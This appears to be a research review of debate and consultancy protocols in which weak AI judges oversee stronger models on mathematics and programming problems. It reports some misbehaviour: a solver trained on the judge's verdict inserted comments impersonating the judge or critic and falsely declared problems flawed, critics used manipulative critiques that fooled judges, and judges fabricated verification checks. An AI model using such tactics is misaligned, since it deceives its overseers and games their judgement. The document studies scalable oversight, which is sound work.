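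Overall accuracy is a misleading measure when the model is strong. A judge that approved every answer would score 84% and 96%, beating both protocols. Sudhir and colleagues illustrated this weakness on GSM8K.

For training, the gap between the judge's approval rates for right and wrong answers matters more. In the example, this gap is 5 percentage points in consultancy and 30 in debate, regardless of the model's accuracy. A model rewarded for the judge's approval would therefore get little extra reward for giving right answers in consultancy. If right and wrong consultants convince judges equally, as Kenton and colleagues found, it would get almost none.

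Elasky and colleagues consider it worse in training to approve a wrong answer than to reject a right one, because the first teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward. Outside training, rejecting right answers can be the larger problem. At 96% accuracy, debate in the example stops 12 more wrong answers per 1,000 problems than consultancy does, but it also rejects 48 more right ones. If an expert has to recheck every rejected solution, the extra work may outweigh the benefit of stopping those 12 wrong answers.

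### Competition mathematics with a critic that may agree

The loss on right answers probably comes partly from requiring the antagonist to attack sound solutions. Kenton and colleagues suggested letting both debaters choose their answers freely, even if they choose the same one. Proposer-critic debate is similar, since the critic may agree with the proposer.

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues compared four formats on their pool of competition problems. In full debate, the judge reads the solution, the critic's opening and later rebuttals from both sides. A shorter version stops after the critic's opening. In full consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution in further speeches, with no critic. In solution-only judging, the judge reads just the solution. All scores are in macro-F1.

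| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems | Full debate | Solution plus critic's opening | Full consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 738 | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 721 | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 745 | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

Debate beats full consultancy in all three pairs, by 0.155, 0.064 and 0.034. Elasky and colleagues count the first two as successes for debate.

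Debate compares much less favourably with solution-only judging than with consultancy. Full debate is 0.049 ahead of solution-only judging for the larger Qwen pair, level for gpt-oss and 0.050 behind for the smaller Qwen pair. Full consultancy scores below solution-only judging in all three pairs, by 0.106, 0.068 and 0.084 respectively. About two thirds of debate's lead over consultancy for the larger Qwen pair, and all of it for gpt-oss, therefore comes from consultancy lowering the score. With consultancy as the only baseline, debate would have scored higher in all three pairs, although it clearly improved on solution-only judging in only one.

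Even that one gain is uncertain, because the post gives no margin of error for it. On 976 programming problems, the same pair's difference between debate and consultancy had a margin of error of about ±0.035. If the margin is similar here, the 0.068 lead for the critic's opening alone is probably real, and the 0.049 lead for full debate is less certain.

Debate's gain over consultancy seems to come mainly from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. With the larger Qwen pair, debate raised the judge's plain accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points but its balanced accuracy by 6.3. Balanced accuracy averages the share of right solutions the judge approves and the share of wrong ones it rejects. If the proposer was right on, say, 75% of the problems, these figures imply that the judge rejected about 14 percentage points more of the wrong solutions and approved about 1 point fewer of the right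 ones. One would hope for this pattern when the critic doesn't have to attack sound solutions.

Debate had a smaller advantage, or none, when the critic was little better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, or when the judge did not check what the critic wrote.

### Why a consultant's defence can do harm

In full consultancy, the judge sees everything it would see in solution-only judging and then reads more speeches from the same model. The judge could ignore these speeches, but when Elasky and colleagues read transcripts by hand, they found that, for their less capable models, full consultancy led to false agreement far more often than either debate or solution-only judging.

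The price problem suggests why. A consultant that has honestly arrived at $80 will defend it by repeating that equal percentages cancel and that 100 − 20 is 80. It made the mistake because it did not check what the second 25% applies to, so its defence is unlikely to mention this. The judge sees the faulty step restated at greater length and with more confidence, without any new test of it. A judge that had doubted the solution may now approve it.

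Length alone doesn't explain the difference, since a full debate is also longer than the bare solution. Elasky and colleagues tested a related possibility on programming problems by adding a second consultant that wrote and defended its own solution. The second consultant did not significantly help the judge in the larger Qwen pair, and in the smaller pair it lowered macro-F1 from 0.694 to 0.638. So adding a second model isn't enough to help the judge if that model only defends its own solution.

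The harm is also not universal. On programming problems, the larger Qwen pair scored slightly higher in full consultancy (0.692) than with the solution alone (0.661). Of the other two pairs, one rose by about 0.012 and the other fell by about the same amount. Elasky and colleagues do not explain the contrast with mathematics. One guess is that a judge can at least follow a test input through a program, but may have no comparable way to check a consultant's defence of an olympiad solution.

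Rebuttals in a debate also let the proposer defend a mistake. With the smallest judge, adding rebuttals to the critic's opening lowered the score from 0.625 to 0.575. Of the other two pairs, one scored 0.019 lower with rebuttals and the other scored 0.019 higher. Elasky and colleagues conclude that rebuttals add nothing to a solution and one critique when the models have not been trained on the protocol.

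### Is a critic that may agree still a debater?

Julian Michael, who led the experiments with human debaters and hidden stories, objected in a comment that this format "just sounds like a scaffolded grader." He wrote that without the adversarial setting, researchers are only experimenting with scaffolding.

A critic that is free to agree can endorse a mistake, as happened in a pilot debate on OlymMATH. The proposer had to find how many sweets a class of 25 students needed and, after a short argument about the worst case, answered 300, which is not the official answer. The critic agreed, calling the derivation "logically sound". An opponent required to disagree would have had to look for an objection, although it might not have found the right one.

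Elasky and colleagues chose a collaborative format to get a fair comparison with open consultancy. In their reply to Michael, they also described a possible reward scheme for training models in the collaborative format. When the proposer and critic disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, both lose if the solution is wrong and get nothing if it is right.

Such a scheme would discourage a critic from agreeing carelessly, but it requires some way to tell when an agreed solution is wrong. An answer key would work, though the cases that need oversight don't have one. Without it, the judge would have to overrule two stronger models that agree with each other.

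Michael is right that these results do not test adversarial debate. They are still useful, because an experimenter with a weak judge and a strong model can add one independent critique today. But the critics had nothing to gain by winning, so the results give little indication of how a critic would behave once training rewarded it based on the judge's verdict.

### What happens when the models train on the judge's verdict

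Some of that evidence comes from Google DeepMind's work of August 2026, in which Kenton and colleagues trained one model to play both the solver and the critic, with rewards based on eight votes by the judge on each solution. The baseline had no critic, so the solver only had to convince the judge. This is solution-only judging used for training, and it is close to Roger's open consultancy.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
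|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the right answers. Kenton and colleagues care more about what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy fell even as the judge voted for it more often, whereas with a critic it stayed near its peak. When there is no answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there, so a protocol that keeps accuracy steady is more useful than the two extra points suggest.

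Roger had asked whether a consultant trained to convince would learn to argue for the truth or for whatever is easiest to defend. The baseline result is discouraging, at least for this judge. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete and in nearly all of them by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared the problem flawed. Under debate, the solver did not learn most of these tactics, although it still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally said the problem was flawed.

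The training runs are also relevant to Michael's objection, because they show that a critic whose prompt allows it to agree will stop agreeing if doing so lowers its reward. The critic ended up behaving the same way whether its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest evidence against every solution, because the reward was the same. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did so later.

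In preliminary runs, the team tried softening the critic's role, either by allowing draws or by using a critic that did not train. Neither did better than having no critic. These were side experiments without detailed results, but they suggest that an adversarial critic may be necessary in training, even if a collaborative one works well without training.

The adversarial critic was not honest. It pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In their summary, Kenton and colleagues compare the ideal critic to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth, and they accept that it may lie. Only the solver's first solution is used, so the critique matters only for its effect on that solution. Kenton and colleagues were less happy with the actual critiques, which used bold type and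 capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution for its "irrefutable" flaw. When they did not limit the critic's visible text, the critic fooled the judge and accuracy collapsed. The successful runs capped critiques at 150 words or fewer.

Rebuttals were more useful here than in Elasky and colleagues' tests, but only with a weakened judge. This judge could not reason privately and had to reply in fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. Letting the solver answer the critique then kept the judge's verdicts more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy. Rebuttals made no difference with the normal judge.

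Part of debate's stability may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver had less opportunity to discover tricks in the same number of steps. A baseline slowed by the same amount would show how much of the stability came from the critic.

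## Making the judge check the steps

A critique is useful only if the judge does something with it. One obvious remedy is to tell the judge to check the solution step by step, but researchers use that phrase for three different procedures. The wrong derivation from the price problem shows how they differ:

1. 25% of $80 is $20.
2. The rise takes the price to $100.
3. The price then falls by the same 25%, which is $20.
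4. The price is now $80.

In written reasoning, the judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The procedure doesn't require it to test step 3, so it might write that the sums are right and that equal percentages cancel, and then approve the solution.

When re-deriving, the judge solves the problem itself, gets $75 and rejects $80 without having to find the mistake. But a judge that also cancels the percentages will get $80 and approve the solution with more confidence than before.

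In step marking, the judge labels each line right or wrong. It can do this without solving the problem, but it must notice in step 3 that the 25% now applies to $100. It also needs a rule for labeling step 4, where the subtraction is correct but the result is false.

### Written reasoning before the verdict

Kenton and colleagues tested only written reasoning in 2024. By default, they told the judge to give only its answer. They also tried telling it to explain its reasoning first, considering the strengths and weaknesses of the arguments. To their surprise, this tended to lower accuracy or make no significant difference. Showing the judge six worked examples did not significantly help either.

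They guess that a weak judge who writes out its own reasoning disregards the better reasoning in the transcript. On the price problem, such a judge would read that the price falls by $25, write that equal percentages cancel, and follow its own reasoning. If the guess is right, written reasoning should do less harm to a judge working alone, which has no better reasoning to ignore. The team also had prompts with and without written reasoning for that baseline, but describes the effect only in general terms.

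Under the alternative prompt, judges had to compare the arguments but did not have to test any step, so a judge could comply fully by writing a fair summary of both sides. The result is therefore weak evidence about re-deriving or step marking. It is also dated, because most current models are trained to reason at length before answering, and none of the four judges had been.

### How often judges check anything

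In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues measured whether judges checked anything themselves, using programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 rather than mathematics. Claude Opus read a sample of verdicts and filled in a questionnaire on each. A verdict counted as verified if the judge had done some work itself, such as tracing the program, building a counterexample, or solving the problem and comparing answers. Restating a debater's claim did not count. The table gives the share of correct verdicts that the judge had verified.

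| Strong model and judge | Solution only | Full consultancy | Solution plus critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

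The judges in the top three rows scored higher with debate than with consultancy and verified 78% to 100% of the time. The other two gained nothing from debate on these tasks and verified less often with a critic than without one. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 67–82% to 16–31%.

The rates themselves are less reliable than the differences between formats. Each rate for the programming problems is based on 51 to 89 verdicts and is uncertain by 10 to 13 percentage points, which is far too little to explain the fall for gpt-oss-20B. No person checked the reviewer's labels, and the near-perfect rates for Opus 4.5 come from a reviewer in the same model family. A reviewer that is too generous to every judge would inflate the rates, but its labels would still show a drop between formats.

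Debate can help a good judge without making it check more often. Qwen3.5-35B, in the top row, verified almost every time in all four formats, yet its macro-F1 was 0.692 with consultancy and 0.833 with debate. The critic seems to have changed what this judge checked.

One programming problem requires building a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total of subtree sizes. The proposed program accepted impossibly small totals. Judging the solution alone, Qwen3.5-35B traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, found no errors, and approved the program. After the critic argued that a three-node tree always has a total of at least 5, the judge worked through a three-node case that neither debater had run and rejected the program.

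Elasky and colleagues call the first kind of checking "verification theater". In 35% to 70% of the cases where judges approved a wrong program, they had run only test cases that the proposer or critic had already published. In the price problem, the equivalent is redoing the two sums, which are correct.

### A claim to test or testimony to summarise

Elasky and colleagues attribute the low rates to judges who summarise criticism as if it were testimony, while others test it as a claim. Suppose the proposer correctly answers $75 and the critic objects that the percentages cancel. The first kind of judge notes that the critic has raised a serious concern about the method, then decides which speaker sounds more credible. The second kind works out 25% of $100 and dismisses the objection. When the critic is right, both judges may well give the same verdict, so accuracy alone can't always distinguish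 them.

Their main example of the failure doesn't fit this description perfectly, because the judge made up a check instead of summarising the critic or deferring to it. A program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right output is 1, and the critic pointed to that input. The gpt-oss-20B judge wrote a table of test cases in which the program handled 0 through a special rule and printed 1, but the program has no such rule. The judge approved the solution with 99% confidence and declared the critic wrong. A made-up check can look much like a real one to a reader who does not run the program.

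If judges test what critics tell them, they should catch many of the critics' mistakes. In their June post, Elasky and colleagues report that the judge's recall, roughly the share of solutions it classified correctly, was lower when the critic was wrong than when it was right. It fell from 0.875 to 0.466 for the larger Qwen pair, from 0.775 to 0.522 for the smaller Qwen pair, and from 0.903 to 0.564 for gpt-oss. They conclude that the judges are probably "just rubber stamping", despite instructions to verify the solution themselves.

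This is hard to reconcile with the verification rates. The judge in the larger Qwen pair has the highest rate of the three, but that pair also has the largest fall. Some of the fall is expected, because critics make their mistakes on harder problems, where judges would do worse anyway. Shared blind spots within a model family may add to it. The rates also cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show what the judge did when it followed the critic into an error. Still, a judge can trace an example in full and endorse what the critic said anyway, for instance because it traces only the critic's example.

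### When orders to verify backfire

Elasky and colleagues also tested whether instructing the judge to verify helps, again on programming problems. Their original prompt contained four instructions that they later removed together. One required the judge to work through an example, and another told it to treat the proposer's defence as biased. The other two favoured the proposer by requiring the judge to have a concrete failing input before rejecting a solution and telling it to lean towards approval when in doubt.

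They removed these instructions because, in full debates, the proposer and critic would correctly agree that a program worked, and the judge would overrule them with its own counterexample, often one containing arithmetic errors. In one case, Qwen3.5-35B claimed that a program overwrote the last item of a list under a condition that the line just above ruled out. The judge then traced the same example twice and got two different outputs, both wrong.

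The table gives macro-F1 with the original prompt and then with the simpler one. The two Qwen judges read the same transcripts.

| Format | Qwen3.5-35B judge | Qwen3.5-122B judge | gpt-oss-20B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 → 0.746 | 0.801 → 0.788 | 0.792 → 0.723 |
| Full consultancy | 0.692 → 0.774 | 0.805 → 0.820 | 0.777 → 0.753 |
| Solution plus critic's opening | 0.846 → 0.847 | 0.847 → 0.846 | 0.769 → 0.707 |
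| Full debate | 0.833 → 0.847 | 0.837 → 0.839 | 0.787 → 0.732 |

With the smaller Qwen judge, the simpler prompt raised the consultancy score by 0.082 and barely changed the debate score. The team did not expect this, since they had seen the invented counterexamples in debates. Debate's lead over consultancy fell from 0.140 to 0.073, so about half of the original lead came from the original prompt lowering the consultancy score. The simpler prompt hardly changed the larger Qwen judge's results.

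Their explanation is that a small judge, given only one side to read and told to distrust it and build its own test, reasons its way to rejecting correct solutions. The error counts suggest that this accounts for at most part of the improvement. With the original prompt, the judge in full consultancy rejected right solutions in 3.5% of all cases and approved wrong ones in 16%. If the simpler prompt had eliminated every wrongful rejection and changed nothing else, macro-F1 would have risen to about 0.73, not the 0.774 they measured. The judge must therefore also have caught more wrong solutions, which could have resulted from removing the two instructions that favoured the proposer. Because the team removed all four instructions at once, their results can't separate the harm done by orders to verify from the harm done by the high standard of proof.

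On gpt-oss-20B the same change lowered the score in every format, although the drop in full consultancy was not statistically significant. Part of the decline was due to formatting. With the simpler prompt, the team's software could read only 87% of debate verdicts, down from over 99%, apparently because the deleted text had also helped this judge lay out its answer. A judge prompt tuned on one model may therefore not suit another.

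### Marking the steps of a mathematical solution

The literature on marking steps in mathematics grew out of work on training models. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* distinguishes outcome reward models, which score a whole solution, from process reward models, which score each step. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback in 2022, and that Lightman and colleagues established the modern approach in 2023 with PRM800K, a large set of step labels.

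Human labels are accurate but expensive, as *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out, so later projects such as Math-Shepherd estimated labels automatically. One method continues a solution many times from a step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. This measures whether the step can still lead to the right answer, not whether it is true, since a solver could recover from a false step by accident or by making a second mistake.

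Many tests require finding only the first wrong step. The reason, according to *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), is that later steps inherit the error, so it is no longer clear what it means for each of them to be correct. Step 4 of the price derivation is an example.

The standard test is ProcessBench, which consists of model-written solutions to problems from four sets, ranging from GSM8K to Omni-MATH (*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, 2026). A checker must identify the first wrong step or say there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one (*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, 2026), so a checker that approves everything scores zero. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists a similar set for logic, Big-Bench Mistake.

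Checkers did fairly well on ProcessBench by 2025. The two critics in *RefCritic* (2025) averaged 68 and 77 on it without training on step labels. Their critiques also grew much longer, from about 500 tokens to 3,500 for one critic and from 3,000 to 8,000 for the other. This suggests locating an error takes a good deal of reasoning, more than a judge can do in a short reply.

Scores fell sharply on harder material. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake, or used a result without justifying it. The table shows the same kind of balanced score for seven of the 29 checkers.

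| Checker | Marking every step | Whole solution right or wrong | Naming the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 70.9 | 83.3 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 71.0 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.5 | 72.5 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench. These scores are from October 2025, and the best current models would probably do better, but several of the small models tested are close in size to the judges in debate experiments.

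Elasky and colleagues paired the two gpt-oss models on competition mathematics, with the larger as critic and the smaller as judge. The models are almost equally good at saying whether a whole solution is right, but the larger is 15 points better at naming the first wrong step. If this carries over to other problems, the critic's advantage over the judge is in locating the mistake. A judge that looks only at the critic's verdict would then gain little, which may be one reason debate did no better than solution-only judging on the competition problems.

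The whole-solution scores are higher partly because Pandit and colleagues derived them from the step labels. A checker that objects to a sound step in a flawed solution still gets the overall verdict right, as in Recchia and colleagues' experiments with planted errors. A newer model had the same difficulty on another kind of task. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers agents that use software tools, Gemini 3 Flash Preview labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8% of the time.

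Weak checkers on the olympiad solutions mostly failed by marking nearly every step correct. Llama 3.3 70B's results imply that it identified the first wrong step in about 1% of flawed solutions and passed about 98% of sound ones. The same model had rejected most of the flawed solutions in Recchia and colleagues' easier mathematics set, where the prompt told it to look for subtle errors. *LSR-Ben* (2026), which covers logic and science, found that general language models tended to report errors that weren't there, while process reward models tended to miss real ones. The language models were generally worst at spotting computational errors. Weak checkers can evidently err in either direction, so telling a judge to be more sceptical may correct one and make another worse.

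Reading from top to bottom can also lead a checker to the wrong line. Suppose the price derivation added a step saying that the price fell by $20 out of $100, or a fifth. That follows from the earlier figures but visibly conflicts with a 25% fall, so a checker might accept step 3 and object to the new step instead. Wang and colleagues try to distinguish where an error enters from where it shows. They check whether each step follows from what comes before it and whether it supports the next step. Where the two checks conflict, they split the passage into smaller steps and check again. Finally, they compare the candidates for the original error. They report consistent improvements over strong baselines.

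Nobody seems to have tested whether step labels help a weak judge in a debate or consultancy. The closest evidence comes from the *Open Proof Corpus*, whose expert graders found a model's notes on possible gaps helpful. A direct test would compare how the same judge does on the same solutions with no help, with step labels from the critic model, and with the critic's argument. Some of the labels should be false, to test whether the judge checks them or just takes the critic's word.

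### Matching the check to the judge

Whether a judge should check the steps itself depends on whether its checks are more reliable than the argument they would replace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the critic is right about 85% of solutions and the judge's own checks are right about 75%. If a judge that had been repeating the critic's verdicts is told to verify and always follows its own checks instead, its accuracy falls by 10 points. Kenton and colleagues suspected this kind of loss in 2024. In the Qwen experiment, the larger judge could follow the instructions without harm, while Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20B are prone to arithmetic mistakes.

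Deferring to the critic is a poor solution for oversight, though, because the 85% holds only while the critic tries to be accurate. A critic rewarded for rejections, like the one Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026, may mislead the judge, and a judge that never tests anything has no protection against that.

The alternative is to give the judge a check it can do. To assess the objection "the method is unsound", a weak judge has to re-derive the whole solution, but it can "work out 25% of $100" with one multiplication. Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding critics for objections that a judge can test, such as a specific counterexample, and asking judges to name the check that would best distinguish between the two accounts. They have not yet tried either. Even a precise objection may not be enough, since on PrOntoQA the judge often failed to use a flaw that a debater had correctly named.

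Before telling a judge to verify whole solutions, an experimenter can test it on single steps already known to be sound or flawed, each paired with a specific objection. If the judge can't tell the valid objections from the invalid ones, telling it to verify whole solutions will probably lead it to invent more counterexamples.

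## Narrowing a dispute to one contested step

A judge that can check one step but not a whole derivation needs to know which step to check. If two debaters each give a complete derivation, the judge can compare their intermediate results to find where the derivations first differ, and then judge only that step.

### Halving a 16-line dispute

Suppose a shop changes a price 16 times, starting from $100. The first ten changes alternate between a 20% cut and a 25% rise, which takes the price down to $80 and back to $100. The eleventh change is a 25% cut and the twelfth is a 20% rise. The last four alternate between halving and doubling the price. One debater says the final price is $90 and the other says $96. Each has handed in a derivation in which line 1 gives the price after one change, line 2 the price after two, and so on. Neither debater may change their derivation afterward.

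The debaters agree on the starting price and disagree on line 16, so the judge looks at the middle line, then at the middle of whichever half must contain the step where they diverge.

| Line checked | First debater | Second debater | Where the split can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $100 | $100 | Lines 9 to 16 |
| 12 | $90 | $96 | Lines 9 to 12 |
| 10 | $100 | $100 | Line 11 or 12 |
| 11 | $75 | $80 | Line 11 |

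Four probes narrow the dispute to line 11. Both debaters accept that the price was $100 at line 10, so the judge only has to take 25% off $100, without checking the other 15 lines. The second debater took off $20, thinking that the cut cancels the rise before it.

Each probe halves the number of lines where the split could be, so a derivation of n lines needs about log₂ n probes, rounded up. That is 7 probes for 100 lines and 20 for a million. Much of debate's theoretical appeal comes from savings of this kind. According to Guan and Hou (2026) in *When Debate Fails*, Irving and colleagues proved that debate with perfect play lets a judge with modest computing time verify answers to any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if the calculation takes impractically long.

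Halving helps little with 16 lines on a page, since a program could compare the two columns at once. It is more useful when a derivation is too long to read or when the debaters produce its lines only on request.

Halving does not always find the first disagreement. Two derivations might differ at lines 3 and 4 but agree again by line 8, and the probes above would still lead to line 11. Missing the earlier disagreement does not matter if everything after line 8 depends only on line 8, which both sides accept.

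### What halving requires

The debaters have to commit to their lines before the judge starts. Otherwise a debater with a wrong answer could decide at each probe whether to disagree, and steer the dispute towards the step this judge finds hardest. Fixed commitments only limit this tactic, because a debater can still plan to put its mistake in a step that looks harmless.

The judge must also be able to decide whether the contested step is valid. On PrOntoQA, the judge often failed to use a flaw that a debater had correctly named, and isolating a step doesn't improve the judge's logic. People can struggle with isolated steps too. Zhang and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

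Halving also doesn't test anything that both sides accept. Elasky and colleagues describe a pilot debate about an inequality for concave sequences. The proposer claimed that the best sequence falls by the same amount at every term. The critic listed this as a claim to examine, then accepted it without checking. The final answer was right, although nobody had justified the step it depended on. If two debaters share this kind of mistake, they agree on the line that contains it, so halving will never lead the judge to it.

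### Derivations that take different routes

The shop example is convenient because line 8 means the same thing in both derivations. Many mathematical disputes lack this property. One example is a dispute over how many two-digit numbers contain at least one 7.

| Line | Debater for 18 | Debater for 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 90 two-digit numbers. | 10 have a 7 in the tens place. |
| 2 | 8 × 9 = 72 of them contain no 7. | 9 have a 7 in the units place. |
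| 3 | 90 − 72 = 18 | 10 + 9 = 19 |

The only mistake is in the last line on the right, which counts 77 twice. But the derivations differ on every line, so a judge who uses halving ends up at line 1, where both statements are true.

One remedy is to use a single derivation and ask the opponent which of its lines it accepts. The debater for 18 would accept the 10 and the 9 and reject the 19. If the opponent can read the whole derivation, it can name the bad line immediately, and the judge doesn't need to search by halving. Critics in proposer-critic debate can do this. But the opponent then has to find a flaw in someone else's reasoning, which can be much harder than comparing two columns of results.

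A dispute can also begin before line 1, over what the problem means. In the pilot debate about sweets for 25 students, the proposer took "regardless of how many questions" to mean that the students could divide up in any way. Its arithmetic was correct, but Elasky and colleagues fault the critic for not testing that interpretation. If an opponent had read the phrase differently, each derivation could have been valid under its own reading, and the judge could not have used calculation to decide which reading to adopt.

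For programming problems, the same team told judges to accept any reasonable interpretation. That rule is riskier in mathematics, where the answer key usually has only one answer, because the judge would approve solutions that are wrong according to the key. A safer rule might be to have both debaters agree on a restatement of the problem first, and to set aside any problem where they can't agree.

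### Splitting a claim into subclaims

Recursive debate replaces the numbered lines with a tree. A debater breaks its claim into subclaims that together imply it, and the opponent picks one to attack. The debater then splits that subclaim, and this repeats until the judge can settle the subclaim in dispute.

The debater for 19 might offer three subclaims: that 10 numbers have a 7 in the tens place, that 9 have a 7 in the units place, and that no number belongs to both groups. If the opponent disputes the third, the judge only has to check 77 and can ignore the opponent's own method of counting. With ten subclaims at each level, three levels are enough to reach any of 1,000 elementary steps, and the judge sees only 30 claims.

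This method is weakest where a debater splits a claim into subclaims. If the debater for 19 leaves out the claim about overlap, both remaining subclaims are true and the opponent has no false subclaim to attack. A proof that omits a case has the same gap. The rules must therefore let the opponent object that the subclaims do not together imply the claim.

Vague subclaims cause a different problem, because a debater can change their meaning after seeing the attack. Suppose a proof uses the phrase "choose N large enough" for a statement about every number x. In one step, the debater lets N depend on x. In a later step, it treats N as a single number that works for every x. Each step looks fine by itself, and when the opponent objects to one, the debater can switch to the other meaning.

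In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed cross-examination as a remedy. The opponent may question a copy of the debater from an earlier point in the debate. Here the opponent would ask the copy from the first step whether N depends on x. The copy has no record of later arguments and can't adapt its answer to them, so a debater that relies on shifting meanings risks contradicting itself. The method suits language models because an experimenter can restore an earlier conversation exactly, which is impossible with a human witness. However, a model's answers can vary from one sample to the next, so an honest debater might occasionally contradict itself too.

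### When nobody can find the flaw

Cross-examination can expose evasion but not a flaw that the debater doesn't know about. Barnes described this problem later in 2020, in *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem*. An obfuscated argument is a long argument known to contain a flaw that neither debater can locate. Guan and Hou give the example of a debater who turns a simple arithmetic claim into subclaims about prime numbers or discrete logarithms, which can be impractical to check.

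Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, perhaps from its own derivation, but finds every step plausible. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1% chance of finding the error. Zhang and colleagues use the general form of this calculation, in which checking one of J requirements at random catches a fault with probability at least 1/J.

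Repeatedly halving the argument does not improve the honest debater's chance of finding the flaw. The debater would have to guess which half contains it, then which half of that half, and so on, and the chance of guessing right every time is still 1 in 100.

The honest debater can then lose because it has to guess when the judge asks it to name the bad step, and 99 times out of 100 it names a sound one. The judge checks that step, finds nothing wrong and has no reason to believe the objection. If the judge instead believed any debater who insists that there is a flaw somewhere, a dishonest debater could defeat every long correct proof by insisting on the same thing. The judge sees much the same transcript whether the proof is flawed or correct, so no rule for deciding between the debaters works in both cases.

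The honest debater can present its own derivation, but this doesn't help if that derivation is also long. The opponent can't find a flaw in it because there is none, and the judge has two long arguments for opposite conclusions, with no identified mistake in either.

To have a 95% chance of finding the one bad step among 100, the judge must check 95 of them. Zhang and colleagues point out that each extra check also gives the judge another chance to wrongly reject a true claim. If the judge wrongly rejects 3% of sound steps, a sound argument passes 95 checks with probability 0.97⁹⁵, or about 6%.

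A few mathematical claims have much better random tests, such as Freivalds' check of a matrix product, one of Zhang and colleagues' examples. To test whether A × B equals C, the judge picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. A wrong product passes each test at most half of the time, so it passes five independent tests at most once in 32, however large the matrices are. The test works because an error anywhere in C can affect the result. A derivation in ordinary prose rarely has such a test.

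It isn't clear how often current models get into this position. Elasky and colleagues say the concern does not directly apply to their protocol, partly because the theory depends on specific differences in computing power between the parties. A milder form could still occur when a critic rightly doubts an olympiad solution but can't say which line is wrong.

### Two theoretical responses and what they assume

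Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed two protocols in response. In the first, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the debaters argue about the result of an agreed computation, some of whose steps require a human judgment. The honest debater runs the whole computation, so it can compare its results with the opponent's and point to the step where they differ. According to Elasky and colleagues, the honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, which grows manageably with the size of the problem. A dishonest debater gains no advantage from having exponentially more. Zhang and colleagues add that the judge in this theory is an efficient program that needs only a few human judgments to catch a wrong claim.

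The protocol assumes that the honest debater can carry out every step of a procedure that people can check. The shop's 16 price changes meet this condition. An olympiad problem may not, since a model can have fairly high confidence in an answer without having a manageable procedure that leads to it. The opponent could then present a long argument, and the honest debater would have no results of its own to compare with it.

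Zhang and colleagues also note that this theory defines correctness by human judgments. In the price problem, if the people supplying the judgments consistently believed that equal percentages cancel, $80 would count as the right answer. The guarantee therefore covers how many judgments the protocol needs, and an experimenter has to establish separately that they are sound.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the same three researchers remove the need for anyone to find the flaw. A prover splits its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. Because the prover gains by exposing bad estimates, it then picks the subclaim whose probability it considers most mistaken, and the debate continues from there.

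In the 100-step argument, the estimator can give every step a probability of 99%. The conclusion can still be false, because a 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps can add up to certainty that one of them is wrong. The dishonest prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, so the step it picks will be sound about 99% of the time. That matches the estimator's prediction and reveals no error in it.

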